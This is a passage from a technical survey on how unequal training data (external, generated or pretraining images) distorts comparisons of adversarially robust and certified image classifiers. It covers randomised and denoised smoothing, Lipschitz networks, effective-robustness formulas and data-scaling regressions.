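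Zhong also lists single scores for four older networks "for completeness", without giving their training data. Zhong notes that the WRN-28-10 with the new loss surpasses three of them, which scored 54.39%, 53.42% and 52.84%. But the TRADES baseline, at 55.19%, also surpasses them, so this lead is no evidence for the new loss. Copied scores like these show roughly where a result stands in the literature. To use them for more than that, a reader would have to look up how each network was trained and on what data.

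### Certified robustness with pretrained parts

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof guarantees the right label under every permitted change. A weak attack can't inflate it, but unequal training data can still distort a comparison between certified methods.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and outputs the most frequent label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain $\ell_2$ length can alter the result. The program estimates the margin from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and set this chance at 0.1%.

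Labelling each model with the amount of its training data lets readers split the gain in certified accuracy by source. For changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, RST(50K+500K) reached 63.8%, the paper's own baseline (50K) reached 58.6%, and the best earlier single network in the comparison reached 53.9%. RST and the baseline had the same training configuration, so the external images account for 5.2 points of the 9.9-point gain over the earlier network. The other 4.7 points come from everything else that differed, including the method of proof. Without the baseline, a reader could have credited the whole gain to the external images.

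Smoothing works poorly with an ordinary classifier, which hasn't learned to recognise noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) solves this by putting a denoiser $D$ in front of an already trained classifier $f$. In the notation of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), with $\delta$ for the random noise, the combined classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(D(x+\delta))=c\big].$$

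The 2020 denoisers were custom-trained, and the results were at best almost as good as those of classifiers trained on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser and combined it with a ready-made classifier, without further training. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of up to 0.5 in $\ell_2$ length, 14 points above the previous best by any method and 30 points above the earlier version of denoised smoothing.

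Unlike DiffPure's score, the 71% figure doesn't depend on the attack, and it is valid whatever data the two parts were trained on. Someone who only wants a robust classifier can use the figure without adjusting for training data.

The 14-point lead is harder to interpret because the method relied on pretraining with larger datasets than the usual ImageNet training set. The 30-point gain over the earlier version came from the same basic procedure with different parts, so better parts must explain most of it. More pretraining data is one likely reason they were better, along with larger networks and newer designs. Isolating the procedure's contribution would require building older methods on the same pretrained classifier, or building the new method from parts trained only on ImageNet's usual images. "For free" means that the method needs no further training after its parts have been pretrained.

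Other certified networks have a Lipschitz bound, a limit built into their design on how fast the output can change as the input changes. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, generated images have raised the certified accuracy of such networks by up to 8 points. The survey also cites a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a million generated images would add more than 20 points. Since the reported gain is at most 8, either the rate soon falls or generated images raise accuracy much less than real ones.

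*LipNeXt* (2026) presents a new Lipschitz-bounded design and reports results with and without generated images in separate tables. The table without generated images also includes scores for LiResNet, an earlier design, trained without them. For the other table, the LipNeXt networks were trained on generated images that an earlier team had released, so a better generator cannot explain any advantage over that team. Separate tables are more informative than a column marking which models used generated images, because they show the same design under both conditions. Increasing network size also had different effects under the two conditions. Without generated images, larger networks kept gaining clean accuracy but eventually lost certified accuracy.

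*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) attributes a competing method's improvements mainly to generated images and architectural changes. It then compares several types of layer within one architecture, using the same loss and generated images for each, and its own layer performs best overall. This is close to a matched-data comparison. However, the paper also introduces the shared loss, which may favor its own layer.

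### Subtracting a reference accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares robust networks with normally trained ones. For each of 186 networks from RobustBench, it calculates

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=a-r,$$

where $a$ is the robust network's clean accuracy and $r$ is a reference, such as the best or median published accuracy of normally trained networks. It calculates these references once over all published entries and once without those flagged for extra data.

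Excluding models trained on extra data barely changes the median accuracy on CIFAR-10, which falls from 98.9% to 98.7%. On CIFAR-100 it falls from 90.95% to 90.00%. The best accuracy is the same with and without these models on all three datasets, which is suspicious. On ImageNet it is 91.0%, the score of CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of images. The filter relies on a flag from the website Papers with Code. *VanillaBench* warns that the flag may not capture every case, and CoCa seems to lack it.

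RobustBench's flags for additional data also understate how many of the robust networks used it. *VanillaBench* counts 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 networks as trained with additional data. Including the 19 leading networks that used generated images but are not flagged would raise this to about 46%.

Even a correct reference would not adjust for the data used to train the robust network. A normally trained WRN-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 96.0%. The same architecture reaches 84.3% when trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, and 92.4% with Wang and colleagues' 20 million generated images. The apparent loss of clean accuracy from robust training falls from 11.7 to 3.6 points, but the normally trained network never had the generated images, which might have improved it as well.

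### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used a reference that depends on how accurate each network is. They were studying natural distribution shifts. Classifiers that do better on the standard test set usually do better on photographs from a new source too. To separate the two, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary ImageNet classifiers that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from standard accuracy. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

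$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one. The curve has the form

$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

with expit as the inverse of logit, and $w$ and $b$ estimated from the ordinary classifiers.

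In an example by Taori and colleagues, one network's accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on the new photographs and another's drops from 90% to 76%. Suppose the fit gives $w=1$ and $b=-0.5$ (invented values). The curve predicts 70.8% for the first network and 84.5% for the second, so their effective robustness is +4.2 and −8.5 points. The second network is still one point more accurate on the new photographs.

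Effective robustness requires only test results, so researchers can calculate it for models with private training data. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. On new test sets, it was mainly the models trained on much more data than usual that did better than their standard accuracy predicted, and their gains were small. One trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 percentage points. Of two trained on JFT-300M, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.23, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the result.

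A high $\rho$ can also come from low standard accuracy. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered their accuracy on the difficult frames by an average of 8.5 points compared with the same kind of network trained normally. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend checking both figures.

### Why the formula needed a second test set

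Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that when models have different training data, the choice of standard test set can change which ones seem more robust. They compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and were trained here on a captioned collection called YFCC. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when held-out YFCC images were used instead.

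The reason is that a network scores relatively low on a standard test set that doesn't match its training data. The curve then predicts a low score on the new photographs as well, and the network easily beats it. Shi and colleagues therefore used two standard test sets, one for each source of training data, and predicted accuracy from both:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

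They also compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on 15 million images from LAION, another captioned web collection. Average effective robustness over four shifted test sets was, in points:

| Training data | ImageNet test set only | Both test sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| A mixture of the two | 3.32 | 0.16 |

With both test sets, the LAION models' apparent advantage disappears. The values in the last column are close to zero partly because Shi and colleagues fitted the formula to the same networks that appear in the table. Downloaded models that they left out of the fit are a better test. For CLIP models that another team trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions.

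The formula subtracts any accuracy gain shared by all the test sets, so the larger dataset may have helped even if the value is near zero. The correction also requires a test set that matches each source of training data, so it can't be applied directly to networks trained on private data. Only the original version is available for those networks, and its result may depend on the choice of test set.

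### Effective robustness under attack

Neither version of effective robustness was designed for adversarial attacks. Both predict from standard accuracy, which can be high in a network with no robustness at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, adapted the idea by using robust accuracy on both sides:

$$R'(f)=R_{\text{ood}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{id}}(f)\big).$$

Here $R_{\text{id}}$ is robust accuracy on the standard test set, $R_{\text{ood}}$ is robust accuracy after a shift, and $\beta$ is a straight line. The study tested 706 robust networks on other test sets, on corrupted images, and against attacks absent from their training.

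For the other test sets and corruptions on CIFAR-10, their fitted lines average to $\beta(R)=0.715R-5.2$, where $R$ is robust accuracy on the standard test set and $\beta(R)$ is the predicted robust accuracy after the shift, both in percent. The original TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 52.7% on the standard test set, so the line predicts 32.4% after the shift, and the measured figure is 31.7%. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained with 50 million generated images, scores 70.8% on the standard test set, so the line predicts 45.4%, and the measured figure is 44.5%. Both networks are slightly less than a point below the line. The second network is 13 points more robust after the shift, but its effective robustness is no better, because effective robustness is the measured figure minus the predicted one. This measure can't show how much of the 13-point difference comes from data, architecture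 or training.

In a direct test, networks trained with extra data had higher robust accuracy and higher effective robustness, both on shifted images and against unfamiliar attacks. Effective robustness changed by at most about 2.5 points. Real images had no clear advantage over generated ones, except that they raised effective robustness more against unfamiliar attacks.

The gain on other test images was slightly larger than the line predicts. Pan and colleagues argue that generated images help because they resemble the test images, but if that were the main reason, the gain should have been smaller. The generated images came from the 2021 DeepMind study, so the result is weaker evidence about the much larger sets that later studies used.

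### Models trained on up to 22 billion images

Another approach is to include the amount of training data in the regression. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the model to get wrong, and averaged it over six types of attack. The fitted line is

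$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images}),$$

so ten times as much data goes with a success rate about 3.2 points lower. Over the full range of dataset sizes, the difference is 13.5 points.

These attacks are very different from PGD or AutoAttack. They are black-box changes, which don't use the network's gradients: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, pasted objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. The changes can be large and obvious, and they aren't optimised to do the most harm. A model could do well on these tests and still score zero under AutoAttack at 4/255, as Bai and colleagues' normally trained networks did. The 3.2 points therefore can't be used to correct for unequal data on RobustBench. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest repeating the study with gradient-based attacks.

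The models also differ in much more than data. Larger datasets tended to go with larger networks (the correlation was 0.59), so the researchers fitted a second formula with both:

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights}).$$

When the formula includes network size, the effect of ten times as much data falls from 3.16 points to 0.46, and the effect over the full range falls from 13.5 points to 2.0. Zimmerli and colleagues defend the first formula, which omits network size, as more realistic because in practice nobody trains a huge network on a small dataset. That formula is reasonable for predicting how a typical model with more data will perform, but it doesn't help estimate how much the same network would gain from more images.

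The second formula still leaves out the training method, the architecture and how carefully people selected the images. Even the way the models assigned labels varied. The CLIP models matched pictures with short text descriptions, while some others received a new final layer trained on ImageNet. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected, unlabeled images. Its attack success rate was 10.3%, while the first formula predicts about 30% for a dataset of that size. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

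Comparisons within one family of models are more informative because fewer things differ. For a given CLIP architecture, the models trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust to these changes. The datasets also differed in source and quality, so the number of images is not the only possible explanation.
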